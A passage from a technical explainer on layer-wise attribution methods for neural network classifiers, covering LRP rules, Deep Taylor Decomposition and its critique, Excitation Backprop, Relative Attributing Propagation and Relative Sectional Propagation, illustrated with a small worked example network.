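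Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ·(wⱼₖ + γ·wⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ·(wᵢₖ + γ·wᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ is 0, and practically the same as the z⁺ rule when γ is very large. A programming tutorial from TU Berlin computes LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ with one formula, in which the user chooses ε and a function that modifies the weights.

### A rule for pixels

The rules so far suit layers whose inputs are activations, where 0 means that a feature is absent. A pixel with value 0 may instead be black, or medium grey if the software has shifted the values to average zero. The bounded-input rule, or zᴮ rule, replaces the zero with the lowest and highest values a pixel can have:

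Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼ·wⱼₖ − low·wⱼₖ⁺ − high·wⱼₖ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢ·wᵢₖ − low·wᵢₖ⁺ − high·wᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ

Each term measures how far the pixel is from the value that would contribute least to the neuron's activation. That value is the lowest possible pixel value if the weight is positive and the highest if it is negative.

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives a white pixel of value 1 and a black pixel of value 0 has a weighted sum of 2·1 − 1·0 = 2. LRP-0 assigns all of the neuron's relevance to the white pixel. Under the zᴮ rule, the terms are 2 for the white pixel and 1 for the black one, so the black pixel gets a third of the relevance. This is reasonable, since a white pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's activation to 1. The zᴮ rule can therefore assign relevance to black objects, whose pixels always get zero from gradient × input.

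### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules mostly by judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from a mathematical principle. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, a slope times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the reference point, only the products remain:

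f(x) ≈ Σᵢ slopeᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The reference point x̃ is then called a root point, and each product is the relevance of one input. Ideally, the root point for a photograph of a building would be the same photograph with only the building blurred.

Applying this to a whole network rarely works because the nearest root point may look identical to the original image, finding a root point can be slow or impossible, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands each neuron's relevance separately, in terms of the activations one layer below.

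The output of the small network is h₁ − h₂, and the hidden activations are (13, 6). The z⁺ rule finds a root point, where the output is zero, by lowering only the activations with positive weights. Lowering h₁ from 13 to 6 gives the root point (6, 6). Since h₁ changes by 7 and h₂ doesn't change, their relevances are 7 and 0. LRP-0 corresponds to the root point (0, 0) instead. The distances from that point are 13 and 6, and multiplying them by the weights 1 and −1 gives relevances of 13 and −6.

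Redistributing the 7 units of relevance at h₁ requires another root point, this time in the input space. Any point where x₁ + 3·x₂ + 2·x₃ = 0 works, and different choices lead to different rules.

| Root point for h₁ | Rule | Relevance of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | z⁺ rule | (2.15, 1.62, 3.23) |
| (3.07, −1.79, 1.14), the nearest | w² rule | (0.5, 4.5, 2) |

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which are 1, 9 and 4 in this example. It ranks x₂ first, while the z⁺ rule ranks x₃ first.

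Montavon and colleagues choose a root point that is a possible input. The nearest root point contains −1.79, which no ReLU can output, so they use the z⁺ rule for layers that follow a ReLU. They use the w² rule if the inputs can take any value and the zᴮ rule for pixels. These rules produce maps that are conservative and have no negative scores. Montavon and colleagues call these maps "consistent". Ruling out negative scores assumes that the network contains no evidence against the class, but in the small network h₂ lowers the output by 6.

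One experiment used a network with 400 hidden neurons, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Maps of squared gradients put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. The w² rule gave blurred maps that didn't quite line up with the digit, while the zᴮ rule's maps were blurred but complete and well aligned. The researchers also confirmed that the relevance added up to the network's output. Their rules guarantee this for this network, so it is a check on the mathematics, not on whether the right pixels scored highly.

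Extending the theory to deep networks takes one more assumption. Expanding the relevance of h₁ requires knowing how that relevance depends on the inputs, and in a deep network this dependence runs through all the layers above h₁. Montavon and colleagues approximate a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, which is 7/13 for h₁. They can then treat each neuron separately and apply the same rules in every layer down to the input.

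### Objections to the root points

Some LRP maps barely change when a different class is explained. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined that theory for this reason and concluded that it does not support the rules people had derived from it.

Sixt and Landgraf's main argument concerns how root points depend on the input. They prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the network's ordinary gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point at zero, this is gradient × input, which produces the kind of noisy map that the theory was supposed to improve on.

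Alternatively, the root points move with the input, as they do under the z⁺ rule. In the small network, the root point (6, 6) would become (5, 5) if h₂ were 5. How the root point moves then affects the calculation for the layer below, and the theory hardly restricts this movement. One can justify any map by choosing suitable root points. They write that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

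Sixt and Landgraf also found that the rules used in practice violate a condition of the Taylor expansion. A ReLU network consists of linear regions, within which the gradient is constant, and an expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. The rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf tested it on a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, as all of them should have. For 13.9%, the network's output was exactly the same as for the input, so these root points can't explain the output. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and larger networks have many more regions.

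Another weakness of the approximation is that its supposed constant can change with the input. In the small network, if x₃ falls from 3 to 0, h₁ falls from 13 to 7 and h₂ from 6 to 0. The output is still 7, and the z⁺ rule still assigns all of it to h₁. The relevance of h₁ therefore doesn't depend on x₃, but the supposed constant rises from 7/13 to 1. An exact expansion of this relevance around zero would give the three inputs relevances of (4, 3, 0). The z⁺ rule gives x₃ the largest share only because it treats the constant as fixed.

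Samek and colleagues had defended the approximation before this critique appeared, arguing that a neuron's activation affects the "constant" only through two nested sums over many other neurons, which dilutes its influence. This is plausible for a layer with thousands of neurons that each contribute a little, but much less so for the small network, where x₃ supplies almost half of h₁'s weighted sum. The argument is also informal, with no bound on the error, and it doesn't address the complaint that the theory permits almost any root point.

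Researchers still use the framework, for example to derive rules for transformers in *AttnLRP* (2024). Others have looked for a different foundation. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) analyse LRP without root points. They write it as a product of matrices, like the gradient, but replace each layer's weights with the shares that the rule assigns. They acknowledge that the reasons for LRP's good results in tests "remain insufficiently understood".

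The critique removes an argument for trusting the rules, but it doesn't show that every map they produce is wrong. Any argument for a particular rule has to be based on how its maps perform.

### Why practitioners vary the rule by depth

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the entire network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe how researchers gradually moved to composite LRP, which uses different rules in different parts of the network. The practice spread because the maps looked better, and their paper was the first to measure the effect. A typical combination for a convolutional classifier has three parts:

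- LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output
- LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers
- the zᴮ rule or the flat rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, in the first layer or layers

Near the output, negative contributions should be kept because they help to distinguish one class from another. The z⁺ rule is also unsuitable there because it is meant for positive scores, and a logit can be negative. If y were −7, the rule would assign −7 to h₁, even though h₁ had raised the score. LRP-0 and LRP-ε don't have this problem, and they don't produce much noise over only a few layers.

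Noise builds up in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that after so many nonlinear layers, it is hard to separate each pixel's positive or negative effect. It is more practical to give a group of neighbouring pixels their combined relevance, and rules that favour positive contributions, such as LRP-γ, do roughly this.

In the small network, LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule can differ only at the output layer, because the only negative weight leads to the output. Using LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺ rule below gives (4, 3, 0), the same as using LRP-0 throughout. Using the z⁺ rule at the output and LRP-0 below gives (2.15, 1.62, 3.23), the same as using the z⁺ rule throughout.

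The map becomes coarser as more layers use the flat rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied composite LRP to a photograph of a dog and a cat. When only the three lowest convolutional layers used the flat rule, the map for "tiger cat" still showed local features. When all the convolutional and pooling layers used it, the map became a coarse patch over the animal, similar to a class activation map but with negative scores too. The flat rule does not suit fully connected layers, because every neuron there takes input from the whole image and an equal split would erase all information about location.

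At a max pooling layer, LRP assigns all the relevance to the largest value in each block. It treats average pooling as a linear layer with equal positive weights. Before applying LRP, users normally merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations, into a neighbouring layer. This leaves the network's output unchanged.

Composite LRP is now common in applied work. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. The user must still choose ε, α and the layers at which to switch rules. Sixt and Landgraf object that the usual reasons for these choices are vague. They add that the combination depends on distant parts of the image mixing very little before the last layers of a convolutional network. If the final convolutional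 grid has 8 by 8 cells, the rule used in the upper layers can make each cell's region brighter or darker, but the z⁺ rule fixes the pattern within it.

### Recent variants

In *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) propose the absLRP rule to correct what they see as a fault in the z⁺ rule. They compare two networks, each with inputs (1, 1) and an output that sums two hidden neurons.

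| | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output | z⁺ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Network B | 2 − 1 = 1 | −5 + 6 = 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |

In network B, the second input contributes 6 to its hidden neuron, three times what the first input contributes to the other hidden neuron. The z⁺ rule still scores the inputs equally, because it uses only each input's share of the positive contributions to a neuron. AbsLRP also uses the absolute size of the contributions, so it scores the second input higher. Arguably, though, the two hidden neurons should get equal relevance, because each adds exactly 1 to the output. LRP-0, which keeps the negative contributions, also separates the inputs, giving (−3, 5). Vukadin and colleagues report better results with AbsLRP than with existing methods on three image classifiers, including a transformer, judged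 partly by a combined measure they designed themselves.

Another variant, SmoothLRP, applies SmoothGrad's averaging to LRP maps. Binder and colleagues calculated how many noisy copies this needs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies for both LRP and gradients, but for gradients it also depends on the size of the network's weights, which it doesn't for LRP-αβ. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by 10 makes the gradient ten times as large, but LRP-αβ still gives each input the same share of a neuron's relevance because all contributions to the neuron grow by the same factor.

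## Excitation Backprop

Like LRP, Excitation Backprop passes a score backwards layer by layer, but its score is a probability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, adapted the method from a model of how human vision picks out the part of a scene that matters for a task. They wanted maps that could locate objects in photographs as well as explain a classifier's decision.

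### From a strict contest to a lottery

The model is Selective Tuning, which Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995) presented in detail in *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*. It treats vision as a stack of layers in which higher neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field. A strong response at the top shows that something is present, but not exactly where. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Attending to visual motion*, describe how a search back down the layers recovers the location:

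1. The neurons in the top layer compete, and those with the strongest response win.
2. The winner starts a new contest among its direct inputs.
3. The model suppresses the connections from the losers, so that they no longer affect the winner.
4. The contest repeats in each lower layer until it reaches the image.

This kind of competition is called winner-take-all. The remaining connections form a beam from the top of the network to one region of the image. With the other connections suppressed, the top neuron responds as if the attended object were on a blank background.

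A strict winner-take-all rule produces a map of ones and zeros. Suppose the largest contribution (activation times weight) wins at each step in the small network. Hidden neuron h₁ contributes 13 to the output and h₂ contributes −6, so h₁ wins. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ contribute 4, 3 and 6 to h₁, so x₃ wins and the map is (0, 0, 1). The map does not show that x₁ came second.

Zhang and colleagues replaced each contest between neurons with a random selection, in which a neuron's chance of being chosen is proportional to its contribution. The map then shows probabilities, which can capture small differences between the maps for two classes.

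Strict selection can also work in modern classifiers. *STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) keeps only the largest positive contributions to each neuron and, in convolutional layers, only one connected region of them. On average, less than 0.3% of the possible backward structure was active. Boxes drawn from its maps had an error rate of 38.6%, compared with 38.7% for Excitation Backprop on the same classifier.

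### Winning probabilities

The conditional winning probability P(j | k) is the chance that neuron j wins if neuron k in the layer above has already won:

P(j | k) = aⱼ·wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ if wⱼₖ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The sum covers only the inputs to neuron k with non-negative weights. Zhang and colleagues call these connections excitatory, which gives the method its name. The activation aⱼ measures how strongly a feature is present, and the weight wⱼₖ measures how much k responds to it.

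The marginal winning probability P(j) is the chance that j wins at all. It adds up the ways of reaching j from the layer above:

P(j) = Σₖ P(j | k) · P(k)

The user chooses the probabilities at the output, normally 1 for the class being explained and 0 for the others. In the small network, the output y starts with probability 1.

| Neuron | Calculation | Marginal winning probability |
|---|---|---|
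| h₁ | 13/13 · 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | excluded, negative weight | 0 |
| x₁ | 4/13 · 1 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| x₂ | 3/13 · 1 | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 |
| x₃ | 6/13 · 1 | 6/13 ≈ 0.46 |

Input x₃ ranks first, as it did under the z⁺ rule. These scores are the z⁺ scores divided by 7, because the two rules are equivalent for non-negative activations, as Samek and colleagues pointed out.

Starting from 1 also discards the size of the logit, so Excitation Backprop can show where the evidence for a class lies, but not how strong it is. If all the weights into y were a hundred times smaller, the logit would be 0.07 instead of 7, but the map would be the same.

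### The random walk

The same conditional probabilities describe a random walk that starts at the output, moves at each step to one of the current neuron's inputs, and stops at the bottom of the network. Of 1,300 walks through the small network, on average 400 would end at x₁, 300 at x₂ and 600 at x₃.

This random walk is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current position and the walk eventually reaches a state it can't leave. P(j) is the expected number of visits to neuron j. In a feedforward network the walker never returns to a neuron, so this number is also the probability of visiting it. The general method for calculating expected visits is to invert a matrix, but here a single pass down the layers is enough.

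The probabilities in each layer normally add up to 1, but some probability is lost when it reaches a neuron that is active only because of its bias. For example, ReLU(5 − x) outputs 3 when x is 2, even though its only weight is negative. Zhang and colleagues set the conditional probabilities to zero in this case, so the neuron passes none of its probability to the layer below.

The walker can't cross negative weights, so the map leaves out evidence against the class. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) removes this restriction by turning the walk into a two-player game. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and visits during the opponent's turns count against a neuron. With suitable settings, this game reproduces every version of LRP-αβ, including those with negative scores.

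### Two assumptions about neurons

The formula gives valid probabilities only if activations are never negative. This is one of the method's two assumptions, and ReLU guarantees it. If activations could be negative, a neuron might have two inputs with activations 3 and −2, both with a weight of 1. Their shares would be 3/1 and −2/1, or 300% and −200%. Excluding negative weights would then also be wrong, because a negative activation times a negative weight raises the neuron's weighted sum.

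Some activation functions, such as tanh, can be negative but have a minimum. Excitation Backprop handles them by subtracting the minimum from every activation before calculating the shares. For tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, this means adding 1, so that the values lie between 0 and 2. The paper's formula adds the minimum instead, which appears to be a sign error because it would put tanh values between −2 and 0.

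Even with the corrected shift, a tanh neuron with an activation of 0 counts as 1 and can receive probability, although it contributes nothing to the next layer. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, which extends the method to recurrent networks that process a video frame by frame. They replaced tanh with ReLU and found that the networks classified actions and wrote captions about as well as before.

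The other assumption is that each neuron detects some visual feature, and that a higher activation means more confidence that the feature is present. Selective Tuning similarly treats a neuron's response as a measure of how well the input matches its preferred pattern. If this assumption is false, the formula still gives probabilities, but the walk may lead to the wrong parts of the image. For example, suppose a neuron is active everywhere except on stripes. If it has a positive weight for some class, the walk will lead to parts of the image without stripes, even though no feature there caused the activation.

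Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with studies that found neurons that respond to edges and colours in lower layers and to objects and body parts in higher ones. These findings make the assumption plausible for many neurons but don't establish it for all.

### The calculation for one layer

The calculation for a convolutional or fully connected layer takes five steps. The numbers below are for the lower layer of the small network, where the hidden neurons have probabilities (1, 0).

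1. Replace negative weights with zero. The weights into h₁ remain (1, 3, 2), and those into h₂ remain (0, 0, 2).
2. Run the layer forward with these weights and no bias. This gives (13, 6).
3. Divide the probability of each upper neuron by this result. This gives (1/13, 0).
4. Pass these values backward through the same weights, as in a gradient calculation. This gives (1/13, 3/13, 2/13).
5. Multiply by the activations of the lower neurons, which are (4, 1, 3). This gives (4/13, 3/13, 6/13).

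Steps 2 and 4 use the ordinary forward and backward operations of deep learning software, so the method is easy to add to an existing program. These two steps also take most of the computing time. A full pass takes about twice as long as calculating a gradient, but stopping at an intermediate layer saves time.

Probability passes through ReLU and pooling layers in the same way as relevance does in LRP.

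ResNets are harder because their skip connections add two branches. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* splits the probability between the branches in proportion to their values. One of these values can be negative because the ReLU comes after the addition. The shares can then be 300% and −200%, as in the example above, so they are no longer probabilities.

### Why the map usually stops at an intermediate layer

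Classifiers often subtract the average colour from each pixel, which makes some pixel values negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop propagating probabilities at an intermediate layer, before they reach the pixels. They then add up the probabilities of all channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. The small network doesn't have this problem because its inputs are all positive.

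As with Grad-CAM, the choice of layer affects the map. Maps from higher layers capture more of an object but locate it less precisely. Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each classifier by testing on separate images. They used the fourth of five pooling layers in VGG-16 and the second pooling layer in GoogleNet, another convolutional classifier.

The exact choice of layer made little difference in a GoogleNet test that compared grids with 56, 14 and 7 positions along the shorter side. Accuracy at finding objects dropped slightly on the coarsest grid. Maps of gradient size failed completely there because they ignore that layer's activations, and the gradients in each channel are the same at every position because GoogleNet ends in global average pooling.

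### The contrastive version

The plain method can give similar maps for different classes. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a contrastive map. They imagined an extra output unit, called the dual, with the same weights as the class's output unit but with the signs reversed. The dual of an elephant unit detects "non-elephant".

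The contrastive version runs the top layer twice, once with the original weights and once with the reversed ones. It subtracts the second result from the first, propagates the difference down through the remaining layers, and replaces negative scores with zero. In matrix form, before the last step,

map = P₀ · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁

where P₀ holds the starting probabilities, P₁ and P̄₁ hold the conditional probabilities for the top layer with original and reversed weights, and the other matrices hold those for the layers below. Because the calculation is linear, propagating the difference once gives the same result as computing two complete maps and subtracting them.

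In the small network, the output weights are 1 and −1, so the dual has weights −1 and 1. All of the dual's probability goes to h₂, and from there to x₃.

| | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 1 | 0 | 4/13 | 3/13 | 6/13 |
| Dual of y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | 4/13 | 3/13 | −7/13 |
| Final map | | | 4/13 | 3/13 | 0 |

x₁ replaces x₃ as the highest-ranked input. Cancellation happens at x₃, which both walks reach. Nothing cancels among the hidden neurons, because a nonzero weight can be positive for either the class or its dual, but not both.

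The two maps each sum to 1, so their difference sums to 0 and must contain some positive scores unless the maps are identical.

The final map is proportional to the LRP-0 map of (4, 3, 0) only by coincidence. The contrastive version gives the class and its dual equal weight, however weak the evidence against the class is. If the weight from h₂ to the output were −0.1 instead of −1, the output would be 12.4, and x₃ would contribute 5.4 of it, more than either of the other inputs. The contrastive map would still be (4/13, 3/13, 0). Researchers also dispute whether subtraction solves the problem of maps that barely depend on the class.

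Contrastive maps highlight whatever distinguishes a class from the others, which may not be the object a person would mark. Bargal and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 videos of people performing actions, using a network that processed each frame separately. The highest score fell on the person in 55.8% of frames with the plain method and 37.0% with the contrastive one. People appear in every class, so they do little to distinguish one action from another. The contrastive map highlighted the waves in a surfing video and the hoop in a video of a basketball dunk.

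Excitation Backprop can be useful for studying a classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 6 million stock photographs with about 18,000 tags. In a family photograph, the map for "couple" highlighted the two adults, while the map for "father" mostly highlighted the child. This suggests that the classifier had learned to associate "father" with the presence of a child.

### What the normalisation contributes

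Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the contrastive method on GoogleNet with difficult photographs from VOC07, a collection with 20 kinds of object. In these photographs, the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image, and at least one other kind of object is present. A map succeeds if its highest score falls on a target object or within 15 pixels of one.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
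| Contrastive, without normalisation | 41.6% |
| Contrastive, normalised only at the end | 58.1% |
| Contrastive, full method | 72.3% |

The unnormalised variant passes on each neuron's activation times positive weight without dividing by the total. It did slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 42.6%. The subtraction goes wrong in the small network, where the hidden neurons receive 13 and −6 instead of 1 and −1, and the inputs receive (52, 39, 42). Input x₃ ranks second instead of scoring zero because the signal through h₁ outweighs the one through h₂.

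Late normalisation computes the two unnormalised maps separately, scales each to add up to 1, and then subtracts one from the other. In the small network this gives the same map as the full method, because each walk passes through only one hidden neuron. In a larger network, neurons with large weighted sums still pass on too much within each map, and scaling the finished map can't correct this.

The contrastive step matters too, since the method scored 60.4% on the same photographs without it. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting the dual map in other methods. This doesn't work for maps of gradient size, because reversing the output weights changes only the sign of the gradient, so the two maps are identical and subtracting one from the other leaves zero everywhere. With class activation mapping, the dual map is the original with its sign reversed, so subtraction doubles every score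 and leaves the highest point where it was.

Subtraction did help an improved version of DeconvNet, raising its accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%. This version runs two full backward passes and normalises each map before subtracting. That is within five percentage points of contrastive Excitation Backprop's accuracy, so much of the benefit comes from comparing a class with its opposite, which doesn't require the probabilistic walk.

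## Relative Attributing Propagation

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) gives high relevance to neurons that strongly influence the output, whether they raise the score or lower it. Nam, Gur and colleagues (*Relative Attributing Propagation*, 2020) designed it to fix a problem with LRP-αβ, which can assign large amounts of both positive and negative relevance to the same pixels, so that the two cancel.

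This happens to x₃ in the small network. With α = 2 and β = 1, x₃ receives 6.46 units of relevance through h₁ and −7 through h₂, so it ends up with −0.54. This is the score closest to zero of any input, although more relevance passes through x₃ than through x₁ and x₂ together.

Such overlaps are common because a strongly active neuron contributes heavily through its negative weights as well as its positive ones. In *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, Nam and Lee (2022) illustrate this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. They propagated the relevance for "dog" once along positive weights and once along negative weights, and the two maps looked much the same.

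A near-zero score that results from cancellation can be correct. Setting x₃ to zero leaves the output at 7, so a score near zero accurately describes its net effect. RAP instead measures how heavily the network uses each input, counting both positive and negative effects.

### From contributions to influence

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the signed contribution of each neuron in the last hidden layer to the logit, cⱼ = aⱼ·wⱼ.
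2. Remove the signs and rescale the results so that they still add up to the logit.
3. Pass the relevance down one layer, along both positive and negative contributions.
4. If the layer now has more relevance than the layer above, subtract the surplus in equal parts from all its active neurons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the first layer, and use the zᴮ rule for the pixels.

The formula for step 2, which RAP applies only once, is

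Rⱼ = |cⱼ| · Σᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ |cᵢ|

Step 3 uses a different formula:

R̄ⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ + |zⱼₖ⁻| / Σᵢ |zᵢₖ| ) · Rₖ

The first term is the z⁺ rule, which already distributes all of neuron k's relevance. The second term gives additional relevance to the neurons with negative contributions, and this addition is the surplus that step 4 removes:

Rⱼ = R̄ⱼ − surplus / (number of active neurons in the layer)

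Nam and Lee (2021), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks in Medical Diagnosis*, describe the idea behind these steps as a change of perspective "from value to influence".

In the small network, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ contribute 13 and −6 to the output. The signed contributions add up to 7 and their absolute values to 19, so h₁ receives 13 · 7/19 ≈ 4.79 and h₂ receives 6 · 7/19 ≈ 2.21. Neuron h₂ has positive relevance even though it lowers the output.

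The zᴮ rule needs limits on the inputs, and the small network has none stated, so the calculation here uses step 3 for the last layer too. Neuron h₁ divides its 4.79 units among the inputs in the ratio 4 : 3 : 6, and h₂ passes its 2.21 units to x₃, which gives the map (1.47, 1.11, 4.42). No first-layer weight is negative, so there is no surplus to subtract.

Input x₃ now has 63% of the relevance, more than under any of the LRP rules.

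### The uniform subtraction

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose a neuron has a relevance of 20 and receives contributions of 12, 1 and −7 from three active neurons. The two neurons with positive contributions receive all 20 units, split in the ratio 12 : 1. The neuron with the negative contribution receives another 7/20 of the relevance, or 7 units. The total is now 27, which is 7 too many, so RAP subtracts 7/3 ≈ 2.33 from each of the three.

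| Contribution | Before subtraction | RAP | LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.46 | 16.13 | 36.92 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.79 | 3.08 |
| −7 | 7 | 4.67 | −20 |
| Total | 27 | 20 | 20 |

The weak supporter ends up with negative relevance, while the strong opponent keeps a positive score. LRP-αβ gives both of them the opposite sign.

In a convolutional layer, the subtraction also reaches neurons unrelated to the surplus. Each filter covers one small patch at a time, but RAP subtracts an equal share of the surplus from every active neuron in the layer. Suppose the layer in the example has another 97 active neurons outside the patch, which receive no relevance from elsewhere. Each of the 100 neurons then loses only 0.07. The weak supporter keeps a positive score of 1.47, and the 97 others drop to −0.07.

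This subtraction probably explains much of the contrast in RAP's maps. If most of the relevance is on an object, active neurons in the background receive little, and the subtraction makes their relevance negative. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) describes RAP's rules as heuristics that clearly separate the target object from the background, though Choi is one of RAP's creators.

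### What a negative score means

A negative score means low influence in a RAP map but evidence against the class in an LRP-0 map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the dog may strongly lower the "cat" score. LRP-0 can then mark the dog as negative, whereas RAP can mark it as positive because its influence is large. RAP's negative scores would fall on regions with little influence, such as an empty wall.

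In a RAP map, too, zero doesn't separate pixels that affect the output from those that don't, because the cut-off depends on the size of the surplus and the number of active neurons in each layer.

Scaling the map for display can exaggerate small negative scores. OpenXAI Project's *RAP*, part of a library of explanation methods, divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. If the three scores in the example were pixels, the weak supporter's −0.79 would appear as −1, the strongest possible negative value, and the opponent's 4.67 as 0.29.

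All of this assumes a positive logit. If the neuron in the example had a relevance of −20, the scores would be −16.13, 0.79 and −4.67, so the most influential input would have the most negative score. Nam and Lee (2022) acknowledge that a negative logit reverses the signs in methods of this kind but leaves the strengths unchanged.

Negative outputs are common in robotics. Kim and Choi studied networks that control robot arms by outputting motor torques centred on zero. When a torque was negative, they reversed the signs of the weights leading to it before propagating relevance, so that the scores reflected the size of the torque. They also reversed the signs of negative inputs, such as joint positions, and of the weights attached to them, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

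### Is the subtraction justified?

Vukadin and colleagues, who propose a competing rule, call the equal subtraction arbitrary and say that RAP's creators do not justify it. Conservation can be satisfied without it. In the one-neuron example, multiplying the scores by 20/27 would also restore the total, giving 13.68, 1.14 and 5.19, all positive. Applying the absolute-value formula from step 2 in every layer would instead give 12, 1 and 7, with no surplus to subtract. RAP's negative scores therefore result from the choice to subtract equal amounts, which the network's calculation does not require.

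The subtraction in RAP makes unimportant regions easy to see. That is a reasonable aim for a picture, but it doesn't mean the negative scores measure anything in particular.

Vukadin and colleagues also object that RAP inherits a fault from the z⁺ rule, which ignores the absolute size of a neuron's contributions. In network B, their example of this fault, the z⁺ rule gives the two inputs equal scores. Applying RAP's steps gives nearly equal scores of 1.06 and 0.94.

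RAP's nearly equal scores for the two inputs fit its aim of measuring influence in both directions, because the absolute contributions add up to 7 for each input (2 + 5 and 1 + 6). But the scores would mislead anyone who wanted to know which input supports the output, since the first lowers it by 3 and the second raises it by 5.

### Sensitivity to the class

Dropping the signs at the top of the network removes information about the class. Suppose the small network had a second class with logit h₁ + h₂ = 19. Neuron h₂ lowers the first class's logit and raises the second's, but RAP treats it the same in both cases.

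| Method | Map for h₁ − h₂ | Map for h₁ + h₂ | Share of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) | 0% and 63% |
| z⁺ rule | (2.15, 1.62, 3.23) | (4, 3, 12) | 46% and 63% |
| RAP | (1.47, 1.11, 4.42) | (4, 3, 12) | 63% and 63% |

RAP's two maps differ only by a constant factor, so they would look identical after the usual scaling for display. Even the z⁺ rule produces different maps for the two classes here, because it excludes h₂ from the map for the first class.

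Classes in a real network usually have output weights that differ in size as well as sign, so their RAP maps need not be identical, though they still tend to be similar. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2020) computed a map for each object in images with two clearly visible objects. RAP gave similar maps for both objects, while Grad-CAM highlighted roughly the right one each time. Gur and Wolf had both worked on RAP.

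They also removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the lowest scores, and measured how well VGG-19 classified what was left. They ran this test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the correct class. Grad-CAM's result improved from 37.8 to 39.4 with maps for the correct class, while RAP's was 38.7 both times. The two classes are the same whenever the network is right, so differences in this test are bound to be small.

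Some users may also see no difference between classes because the RAP function in OpenXAI Project's code accepts a target class but doesn't use it. The function always explains the class with the highest logit, so someone who requests a map for "dog" and then one for "cat" gets the same map twice, whatever RAP itself would have produced.

### Relative Sectional Propagation

Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) concede in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation by Analyzing Comparative Gradients* that RAP does not distinguish between the classes a network predicts. Their successor method, Relative Sectional Propagation (RSP), compares the target class with rival, or "hostile", classes before it propagates any relevance. If the network predicts both "person" and "dog", then "dog" is a hostile class when the target is "person".

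The comparison takes place at the last convolutional layer. For each class, RSP weights the channels as Grad-CAM does but doesn't add them up. It then replaces negative values with zero and scales the largest value to 1. With G for these values and n for the number of rivals, RSP then calculates

F = n · G(target) − Σ G(rival)

Positive values of F favour the target, and negative values a rival. If the network predicts only one class, n and F are both 0, so the rivals must be chosen another way. A contrastive version of RSP treats all other classes as rivals.

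The next step, purging, removes contradictions between channels. Suppose F at the dog's position is −0.8 in one channel and 0.1 in another. The sum is negative, so RSP sets the 0.1 to zero. Without purging, the positive and negative relevance would both flow to the same strongly active neurons in the layers below and partly cancel. In one ResNet example without purging, the negative scores appeared in irrelevant places such as the corners of the image instead of on the dog.

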